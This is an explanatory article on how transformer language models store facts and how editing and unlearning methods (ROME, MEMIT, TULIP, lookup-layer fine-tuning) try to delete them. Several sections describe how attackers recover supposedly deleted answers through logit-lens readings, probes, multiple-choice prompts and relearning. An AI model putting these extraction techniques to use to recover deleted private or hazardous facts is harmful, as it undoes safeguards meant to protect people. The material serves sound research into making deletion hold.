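# Deleting Facts from the Intermediate Layers of Transformer Language Models, and Testing Whether the Deletion Holds

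## How a transformer recalls a fact, and what deleting it means

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it learns many facts in the process. Its developers may not want it to know some of these, such as a private person's phone number or instructions for making a weapon. They usually train the model further to decline questions about such facts. But the facts may remain in the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who can download the weights can search for them. A more thorough remedy would change the weights to remove the facts.

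Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested whether existing methods can delete facts from language models, mainly using GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. After a standard edit, GPT-J no longer gave the deleted answer, but the researchers could still recover it from the model's middle layers up to 38% of the time with twenty guesses per fact. To interpret that figure, we need to know how a model gets from a question to an answer and what "deleted" means.

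### One prompt, layer by layer

A competent language model completes the prompt "The Alhambra is in the country of" with "Spain". A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Alhambra" may become two or three tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which in GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, is a list of 1,600 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 in GPT2-XL and 28 in GPT-J. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state.

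Each layer adds something to the hidden state it receives. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$,

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m$ is the output of its feed-forward part, the MLP layer. This running sum is the residual stream. It has a consequence that matters for deletion: whatever an early layer writes into the stream stays there until some later layer writes something that cancels it.

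Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. At each position it assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The MLP layer works on one token at a time:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}(a_i^{\ell} + h_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and the two $W$s are weight matrices. The formula omits a rescaling step, and in GPT-J the MLP layer receives $h_i^{\ell-1}$ alone. Many researchers interpret an MLP layer as a key-value memory. $W_{\text{in}}$ compares the incoming vector with a large set of patterns, the keys. For each key that matches, $W_{\text{out}}$ adds a vector, the value, to the residual stream. If "Alhambra" matches a key, the value might encode "Spain".

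After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the hidden state of the prompt's final token, "of", by the output matrix, which has one row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results, and "Spain" should get the highest probability. The model makes this prediction at the final token, but the building's name appears earlier in the prompt, so at some layer information about the building has to move to the final position.

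### Enrichment and extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested when information reaches the last token. For each of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 factual prompts that the model completed correctly and blocked the last token's attention to the subject's tokens for a few layers at a time. In the middle-to-upper layers, this reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the prompt's other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, and the effect peaked at earlier layers. So the last token seems to receive the relation ("country of") before it receives information about the subject (the Alhambra).

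By that point, the hidden state at the subject's last token encodes much more than the subject's name. The researchers converted this state into vocabulary scores, took the fifty highest-scoring tokens, and measured what share of them, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. That share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT2-XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Most of this added information comes from the early MLP layers. Zeroing several consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token lowered the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention lowered it by less than 30%.

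Extraction comes later, and attention layers do most of it. In 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT2-XL, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last token whose highest-scoring word was the final answer. At least one MLP layer did so in 31.3% of prompts. Attention does more than copy, because the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector before attention moved it to the top.

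Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found comparable stages in newer models: Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They inferred that an edit disrupting only extraction leaves the attribute in the residual stream, where somebody may find another way to get it out.

The two-stage account, enrichment followed by extraction, simplifies the evidence. Geva and colleagues themselves found that in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT2-XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a single attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention layer) had the link from subject to answer in its own weights, so MLP layers are not the only place facts are stored. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as the sum of several mechanisms. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but finds that in models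 based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, factual associations sit more in attention. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, still call the mechanisms of fact storage unclear. The two-stage account is a reasonable working model for GPT-J and GPT2-XL, on which researchers developed the early deletion methods, but a less reliable one for Qwen.

### Reading the middle layers

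In 2020, *interpreting GPT*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, a method that takes little computation and shows how a model's prediction develops across layers. The output matrix normally multiplies only the final layer's hidden state, but it can also multiply those from earlier layers because they have the same length. In GPT-2, the early layers often yielded nonsense, later ones yielded words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses then kept improving. The post offers a plausible explanation, which is that each layer adds to a running sum, so the network is unlikely to change how it encodes information partway through.

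A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose hidden states have two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the output matrix are (2, 0) for "Spain", (1, 1) for "Italy" and (0, 2) for "unknown". Someone has edited this 28-layer model to answer "unknown" to the Alhambra prompt. The logit lens, applied at the last token, might then give these values (all invented):

| Layer | Hidden state | Scores: Spain, Italy, unknown | Probability of "Spain" | Probability of "unknown" |
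|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 15 | (2, 0.5) | 4, 2.5, 1 | 79% | 4% |
| 20 | (3, 1) | 6, 4, 2 | 87% | 2% |
| 28 | (1, 5) | 2, 6, 10 | 0.03% | 98% |

At layer 20, the score for "Spain" is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, and its probability is $e^6/(e^6+e^4+e^2)$, or 87%. Between layers 20 and 28, the model adds (−2, +4) to the stream, and the probability of "Spain" falls to nearly zero. A user who types the prompt sees "unknown", but someone who can read the hidden state at layer 20 can still recover "Spain". Patil and colleagues often observed this pattern in real edited models, where the deleted answer was among the most likely tokens in the middle layers but absent at the end. An edit that targets only the final output isn't optimized to remove the answer from earlier layers.

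The lens can miss information that the model holds. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage in which the word "plasma" had to recur. The model predicted it correctly, but the lens ranked "plasma" low until the last few layers, although the model must have been representing the word in some form all along. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes this to drift in how successive layers represent the same feature. Finding a deleted answer with the lens is therefore good evidence that the answer is still there, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence that it has gone.

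A probe, a small model trained to read a piece of information from another model's hidden states, can detect some of what the lens misses. The lens uses the model's own output matrix and needs no training, whereas a probe learns which directions in the hidden state to use, so it can find an answer that the output matrix would not reveal. Guo and colleagues worked with a set of 1,567 athletes, each of whom plays one of three sports. They trained logistic regressions, which are very simple classifiers, to predict the sport from activations at different layers. They concluded that the model was looking up the sport at the layers where accuracy climbed steeply.

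A probe may pick up information that the model never uses in answering. It may also learn the answers from its training examples, so researchers score it on examples it has not seen. Guo and colleagues' classifiers needed a short list of possible answers, which general factual questions do not supply. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) instead trains a decoder at each layer to write free text, so the decoder can recover an answer nobody listed in advance.

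### Editing and unlearning

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Alhambra, is in the country, Spain). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) note in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. Similarly, deleting "Spain" as the completion of a prompt about the Alhambra may leave "Alhambra" intact as the completion of a prompt about Spain.

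Two research traditions, knowledge editing and machine unlearning, offer tools for deleting a fact, and *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) defines both. Knowledge editing replaces the object of a fact with another, so a model that answered "Spain" should now answer "Portugal", even when the question is reworded, and should otherwise behave as before. Unlike editing, machine unlearning doesn't specify a new answer. It starts from a forget set, a collection of facts or training data, and aims for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on any of it.

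Patil and colleagues used editing methods to delete facts. They argue that unlearning research concentrates on removing the influence of particular training examples, while the problem with a sensitive fact is that the model produces it in reply to a harmless question. An editing method such as ROME (which changes one MLP layer) or MEMIT (which changes several) can delete a fact by making a meaningless word the new answer, or by pushing the probability of the old answer towards zero. Unlearning and editing research have moved closer together, and some recent work treats unlearning as a special case of editing. The amount to forget still varies, from a single address to everything about the person who lives there.

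### Three standards of deletion

The most lenient standard for deletion is based on the model's output, and requires only that the model not give the answer when asked the question. A model that refuses to answer meets this standard, and so does the edited toy model above.

Under a stricter standard, an attacker must be unable to extract the answer, whether by rewording the prompt or by inspecting the model's hidden states. Patil and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the answer appears anywhere in a short list of candidates. The maximum length of the list is the attack budget. A list is enough because a phone number is hardly private once an attacker has narrowed it to ten candidates. The standard's weakness is that it covers only the attacks the tester thought of.

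The most demanding standard compares the model with one that never learned the fact. For ordinary facts nobody has such a model, because it would have to be trained from scratch without any document that mentions the Alhambra. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using invented facts, with twenty question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. The researchers fine-tune (train a little further) one model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. They fine-tune a reference model on only the remaining authors.

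TOFU compares the two models by computing a truth ratio for each question about the forgotten authors, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, adjusted for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are, is then used to check whether the two models' ratios could have come from the same distribution. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test does not detect a difference. In January 2024, none of four baseline methods reached that threshold when only two authors had to be forgotten, even with extra rounds of training. Some methods scored well when there were more authors to forget, but they left the model unusable. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

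Meeting a stricter standard here does not guarantee meeting the weaker ones. A model that had never read about the Alhambra might still rank Spain among its twenty most likely answers because of how the name sounds, and so fail the extraction standard. An edited model that gives "Spain" a probability of practically zero may be easy to tell from an ignorant one because that probability is so low. TOFU's test compares probabilities at the output, so a model could pass it even if the answer were still readable at layer 20.

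### What an ordinary edit has to do

Standard tests of an edit measure whether it works on the prompt it was meant for, carries over to paraphrases, and leaves neighbouring facts unchanged. For example, after an edit that relocates the Alhambra to Portugal, the model should answer "Portugal" to "Which country is home to the Alhambra?" and still place the Prado in Spain.

Meng and colleagues built the dataset CounterFact to measure all of this. Each of its 21,919 records has a false replacement answer and typically two paraphrases and ten prompts about nearby subjects that share the original answer. The older zsRE comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017), which turned relations between entities into plain questions. Editing researchers pair these questions with rephrasings made by translating a question into another language and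 back, as *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) describes.

An edit can easily meet one requirement at the expense of another. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on single CounterFact edits, the model preferred the new answer to the old one on the target prompt every time, but it still preferred the correct answer on only 10.3% of neighbouring prompts. Limiting how far the weights could move raised that figure to 78.6%, but the edit then carried over to just 47.9% of paraphrases. With ROME, the edit carried over to 99.1% of paraphrases, and the model preferred the correct answer on 78.9% of neighbouring prompts, compared with 83.0% for the unedited model. Testing on zsRE would hardly have exposed the damage to neighbouring prompts, because zsRE checks for side effects on unrelated facts. On that check, every method that Meng and colleagues tried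 on GPT2-XL scored about the same as the unedited model.

All of these scores are based on the model's output, so an edit can score well while the answer remains in the hidden states. Before attacking their edited models, Patil and colleagues confirmed that the edits worked by the usual measures. The edits achieved over 90% of the intended change in probability and changed accuracy on random other facts by less than one percentage point. The 38% recovery rate comes from attacks on these same edited models.

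## Choosing which layers to edit

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers by default. Meng and colleagues chose the early-to-middle layers using causal tracing, which estimates where a model processes a fact. The choice matters for deletion because editing a late layer can leave "Spain" readable in earlier layers.

Deleting a fact requires choosing which layers' weights to change and which layers' hidden states the editing objective will cover. These two choices are easy to confuse. ROME changes the weights of one layer, and its objective covers only the output. Most research on localization concerns the first choice, but some work from 2026 concerns the second.

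### Causal tracing

Causal tracing scrambles the subject of a prompt and then repairs the damage one hidden state at a time. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the prompt and stores every hidden state. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the example "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
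2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.1%.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites the hidden state with its clean version. The later layers then compute as usual.

The indirect effect of that hidden state is the probability it recovers:

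$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT2-XL. On average, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored only MLP outputs at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. For MLP outputs, researchers usually restore a window of five or ten neighbouring layers at once, so a peak identifies a range of layers, not an exact one.

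In a further experiment, the researchers restored the hidden state but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect. Those layers seem to matter mainly because the middle MLP layers process their output. The researchers conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

A trace shows which states are sufficient to restore the answer, but not which are necessary. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, explain the difference with logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two components can supply "Seattle", so restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no visible effect because the other still supplies it. In an AND gate, both components are necessary, so corrupting one destroys the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Redundant components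 are the greater problem for deletion, because an edit to one leaves the other intact.

### Attribution patching and path patching

Tracing every component exactly takes a separate run for each one, on every prompt. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Let $M$ be a score for the answer, such as its log-probability, let $a$ be some internal value of the model, and let $\delta$ be the change that patching would make to it. Then

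$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which the score changes with $a$. One backward pass, the computation used in training to find how each weight affects the loss, produces the gradients for all components at once. According to *AtP* (2024), scoring every component on a pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Attribution patching assumes that the score changes linearly with the strength of the patch, but often it doesn't. Suppose the score changes by $4t - 2t^2$ as the patch strength $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The initial slope is 4, so attribution patching predicts a change of 4, but the full patch changes the score by only 2. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports estimates that were roughly double the true effects and only weakly correlated with them ($R^2 = 0.27$). *When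 Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to the quadratic term, which one additional calculation can supply. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so measuring a handful of components exactly may correct much of it.

As described so far, both methods measure a component's total effect on the output, through all routes. Path patching isolates the effect through one route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it for pairs of components, a sender and a receiver. The researcher replaces the sender's output with its value from a different prompt, holds the other attention heads at their original values, and records what the receiver computes. The researcher then runs the original prompt again, changing only the receiver to its recorded value, and measures how much the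 output changes.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Their simplest example is a network with two layers, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ triples its input and $x = 1$. The output is 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting the input to zero only on the route through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ gives 3 × (0 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 6, so that route contributes 6. Setting the output of $f_0$ to zero everywhere lowers the total by 8, because it also removes the 2 that $f_0$ adds directly to the output. In a language model, an MLP layer that writes "Spain" where a later attention head reads it may have almost no direct effect on the output but a large effect through that head.

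Path patching can also show how much an explanation leaves out. In a small two-layer model, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a common account of induction, the skill of continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The routes in that account explained 28.2% of the behaviour. Adding more routes raised the figure to 48.6%.

### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

The traces that guided ROME were averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing an individual fact helps in editing it. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly. ROME and MEMIT can change facts by editing layers 4 to 9, but many of these facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They edited each fact with ROME at nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the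 largest possible rise.

Tracing was nearly useless for choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, while the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

A ceiling effect partly explains this. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. But the result also held when scores had more room to vary. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One version was erasure, in which the edit minimizes the probability of the true answer, and knowing where the fact was stored didn't help there either.

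Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because layers add to a running sum, an edit at one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. Such an edit could change the answer without deleting the fact, since the overridden contributions may still be in the hidden states. The study scored outputs, so it cannot show whether editing layer 6 leaves less of the old answer behind than editing layer 21. Its prompts were short English statements, and its largest model was GPT-J.

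### Editing the layers that look the fact up

Guo and colleagues used tests that can detect such leftovers. They call causal tracing and attribution patching "output tracing" because both score components by their effect on the final answer. They suspected that output tracing favours the components that extract a fact over the MLP layers that look it up, because the extraction components have large, concentrated effects on the output. They instead located the lookup layers and edited only those.

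For the athletes, they chose the MLP layers where their probes' accuracy rose steeply: layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For CounterFact, where such probes don't work, they used path patching twice. They first patched the direct routes from attention heads and MLP layers to the output to find the extraction components. They then patched the routes from MLP layers to those components and kept the MLP layers with the largest effects. Output tracing selected quite different weights. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLP layers and 9% of those in the lookup layers, while causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, respectively.

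The researchers then fine-tuned only the selected weights to produce a new answer, while also training the model to keep other facts and predict ordinary text. They assigned wrong sports to sets of 16 and 64 athletes, and also edited sets of 16 and 64 CounterFact facts. The output-tracing, lookup and random selections contained equal numbers of weights. For comparison, the researchers also trained either all MLP layers or the whole model.

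On the prompts used in training, these methods performed about equally well. Multiple-choice questions separated them. With the edited athletes, only the lookup edits carried over to any meaningful extent, and they beat the other localization methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport. In a related task, the researchers trained the models to forget the sport of every basketball player without supplying a new answer:

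| Weights trained | Correct sport, original prompt | Correct sport, multiple choice | MMLU, a general-knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random selection | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |

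An output test can be badly misleading. In the attribution-patching row, the model never named the right sport when asked in the original way, but it picked the right sport from a list three times out of four.

The researchers also trained probes to identify an athlete's sport from the model's internal activations, using athletes whose sport they had not edited, and then applied the probes to the edited athletes. After edits guided by output tracing, the probes still identified the original sport with almost 100% accuracy in early layers. After lookup edits, they identified the original sport least often, and detected the new one in earlier layers and more consistently. This is what we'd expect if output tracing had led the researchers to change extraction and leave lookup alone.

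In a relearning test, each edited model was also fine-tuned on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested on the other half. Models whose edits were guided by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models with lookup edits.

These results are stronger evidence against choosing weights by output tracing than they are that lookup layers beat MLP layers in general. The probes cover only three sports. On CounterFact, where the facts are more varied, relearning recovered no more than 7% under any method, so that test does not help distinguish the methods. Training the whole model, all MLP layers or even randomly chosen MLP layers was competitive with lookup editing in the relearning test, and also in the probing test on Gemma-2-9B. Tuning may also have affected the results, because the researchers ran attribution patching with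 settings optimized for causal tracing, although they found that the best learning rate depended heavily on the localization.

Guo and colleagues present their work as qualifying the finding by Hase and colleagues, and the two are compatible. Both found causal tracing to be a poor guide to which layers to edit.

### A different layer for each input

Editing a fixed set of layers assumes that the model handles all the facts in roughly the same layers. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with TOFU's fictitious authors and two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One copy had learned about all the authors, while the other, the oracle, had never seen those to be forgotten. The researchers ran the oracle on a question about a forgotten author, replaced its hidden state at the final token with the other copy's state from the same layer, and let the oracle finish. On its own, the oracle predicted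 61% of the answer tokens, presumably because many were easy to guess. With the transplanted state, it predicted all of them.

The oracle's later layers didn't contain the fact, so the missing information must have come from the transplanted vector. Causal tracing can't show this as clearly, because the later layers in a trace belong to a model that has learned the fact and may supply part of the answer. The transplant began to work reliably at very different layers for different answer tokens.

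Outside such experiments there is no oracle, so TULIP estimates this layer with the logit lens. For each token of the answer, it takes the earliest layer from which that token remains the lens's top choice. Training then makes the hidden state $h$ at that layer perpendicular to $w$, the answer token's row in the output matrix, by minimizing

$$\left(\frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}\right)^2$$

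When the first term of the objective is zero, the lens gives the answer token a score of zero. A second term keeps the hidden states for other material close to their original values. The objective applies at the chosen layer, but the edit changes the weights in all the layers up to it, including early lookup layers.

On the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the authors, Kim and colleagues report that TULIP had an average p-value of 0.89 in the comparison with the oracle, where higher means more alike. The best competing method scored 0.54. TULIP also outperformed every fixed layer they tried, and applying the objective at a layer earlier or later than the estimated one made the results worse. Choosing layers per input also helped other methods. RMU pushes hidden states for unwanted material in a random direction at one fixed layer, and its score rose from 0.088 to 0.394 when the layer was chosen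 per input, though in a single run.

TULIP is vulnerable to coarse rounding of the weights, a common way to save memory. At 4 bits per weight, its score fell to 0.30, below RMU's 0.35. The researchers suspect that the edit is too localized to survive rounding. They also judged forgetting by the models' outputs, so it remains unknown whether a probe could find the answer in layers below the one TULIP selects.

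### Different content, and maps that go out of date

The best number of layers to edit may depend on what the model has to forget. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) found that an RMU-style objective they designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3%. Their probes showed that the direction marking toxicity in one layer's hidden states had little in common with the direction in most other layers, which may explain the small reduction. They therefore trained a separate probe for each of nine layers spread across the network and pushed the hidden states at each of these layers away from its probe's direction. This reduced toxicity by 6 to 24%, depending on the model.

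Atil and colleagues varied which layers they intervened on in Llama-3.1-8B, and how many. Intervening on one or two layers mostly left toxicity near its original level, while intervening on three or more reduced it more on average. The choice of layers mattered almost as much as the number, and middle and late layers were especially useful. The comparison covered only one model and only toxicity, so it is weak evidence for how many layers to edit to remove somebody's address. Deleting a fact that the model retrieves in a few MLP layers may require a much narrower intervention than changing a style of speech.

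Researchers usually locate the important components before training, but training can change which components are important. Chen and colleagues tracked this change in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B by repeating the localization throughout fine-tuning. The important components shifted even on tasks that the model had already mastered, and the shift was much larger among attention components than among MLP components.

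The researchers then compared training all of Mistral-7B with training 800 components that they had located beforehand, or 800 random ones. On arithmetic, the located components did better than the whole model but no better than the random ones. For unlearning, they compared hazardous biology with induction, which depends mainly on attention:

| Task to unlearn | Components trained | Forgetting (1 − accuracy) | Accuracy on a retained task |
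|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Hazardous biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Hazardous biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |

Localization made almost no difference to induction, and for biology it gained only two percentage points over a random choice. Chen and colleagues argue that localization looks effective in unlearning research largely because researchers test it on factual knowledge, which sits in MLP layers that change slowly. This is still fairly good news for deleting facts, since the locations it identifies stay roughly valid. Chen and colleagues also tried training the whole model once, locating the important components in the result, and using that selection for a fresh run. This worked better on arithmetic but required training twice.

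### What to choose in practice

If only the model's answers matter, the simplest option is to edit an early-to-middle MLP layer, such as ROME's default in GPT-J, without tracing each fact. Hase and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing the layer by tracing, even on a version of the task they designed to resemble tracing. ROME edits are quick enough that an editor can try several layers and compare the results.

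If other people can download the weights, the evidence best supports editing the lookup layers, because probes recovered less of the original answer after edits there. Finding those layers takes work because probes need a short list of possible answers, and path patching requires someone to interpret the routes in each new model. Training all MLP layers avoids that work, but in the basketball test the resulting edits were somewhat less resistant to multiple-choice questions. It would be a sensible fallback for a mixed set of facts.

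Choosing a layer for each input suits a large forget set, especially when the goal is a model that resembles one that never learned the material. It also doesn't rely on facts being stored in MLP layers, which may matter for Qwen, where facts appear to depend more on attention. Kim and colleagues tested two Qwen models on fictitious business contracts, and TULIP scored 0.75 on both, although a much simpler method matched it on one. Anyone who plans to release the model in 4-bit form should repeat the tests after rounding the weights.

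## Computing the change to the weights

An edit adds a matrix to one of the model's weight matrices. ROME computes the added matrix with a one-line formula. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and LAW build on the same idea, so the formula is worth deriving in full.

### A matrix as a memory

Let $W$ be the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ in the layer to be edited. For each token, $W$ multiplies a vector $k$, which lists how strongly each of the layer's neurons responds, and the product $Wk$ goes into the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat the whole of $k$ as one key and $Wk$ as its value. In GPT2-XL, a key has 6,400 numbers and a value has 1,600.

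Put all the keys the layer has learned side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. Suppose that training has made $W$ the best possible fit, meaning that it minimizes the squared error $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

Nobody trains an MLP layer this way, so this is an idealization. To give the Alhambra a new value, ROME uses the matrix $\hat{W}$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible, on condition that the Alhambra's key $k_*$ returns exactly the new value $v_*$:

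$$\text{minimize } \lVert \hat{W}K - V\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

The standard technique for such problems (Lagrange multipliers) introduces an unknown vector $\Lambda$ and sets the derivative of $\tfrac12\lVert \hat{W}K - V\rVert^2 - \Lambda^T(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$ to zero, which gives $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C$ for $KK^T$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Since $C$ is symmetric,

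$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and using the condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ gives $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer now returns, and the denominator is a single number. The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) points out that this unusual form can reveal which layer was edited.

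$C$ records which neurons respond strongly, and which respond together, in ordinary text. The true $K$ is unknown, but we can estimate $C$ with an average over a sample, because multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't affect the update. Meng and colleagues used 100,000 keys from Wikipedia articles.

### The update worked by hand

The toy model from earlier favoured "Spain" when the hidden state was (3, 1) and "unknown" when it was (1, 5). Suppose, unrealistically, that the MLP layer's value goes straight to the output matrix, and take

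$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

1. The layer currently returns $Wk_* = (3, 1)$, so the gap is $v_* - Wk_* = (-2, 4)$.
2. Dividing each number in $k_*$ by the matching number on the diagonal of $C$ gives $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$. Its product with $k_*$ is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
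3. So $\Lambda = (-2, 4)/1.25 = (-1.6, 3.2)$.
4. The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & -1.6 \\ 0.8 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & -0.6 \\ 0.8 & 4.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (1, 5), as intended.

The Prado's key in this example is (1, 0), which overlaps with the Alhambra's. Before the edit, the layer returned (2, 0) for the Prado, which scores 4 for "Spain" and 0 for "unknown". After the edit, it returns (1.6, 0.8), which scores 3.2 for "Spain" and 1.6 for "unknown". The model still places the Prado in Spain, but the margin over "unknown" falls from 4 to 1.6.

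The model still answers correctly about the Prado because of $C$. Its entries show that ordinary text uses the first coordinate much more than the second, so the formula puts most of the change into the second. If $C$ were the identity matrix, which lacks this information, the Prado's value would have become (1, 2), and the model would have answered "unknown" for it too.

### Finding the key and the value

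To compute the key, Meng and colleagues ran the model with each of 20 short random texts in front of the subject's name, recorded $k$ at the subject's last token each time, and took the average. Without the random texts, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell slightly, from 89.2 to 86.1.

The value takes a search. The researchers replace the MLP layer's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$ and adjust $z$ by gradient descent to minimize

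$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \; + \; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\big\Vert\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P_z$ is the model's probability with $z$ in place, $o_*$ is the new answer, $p$ is the factual prompt, $x_j$ is one of the random texts, and $p'$ is a prompt such as "Alhambra is a". The first term makes the new answer likely. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how far the model's description of the subject has moved from the original. The search takes at most 20 steps and doesn't change any weights. The complete edit took about two seconds for GPT2-XL on one workstation GPU.

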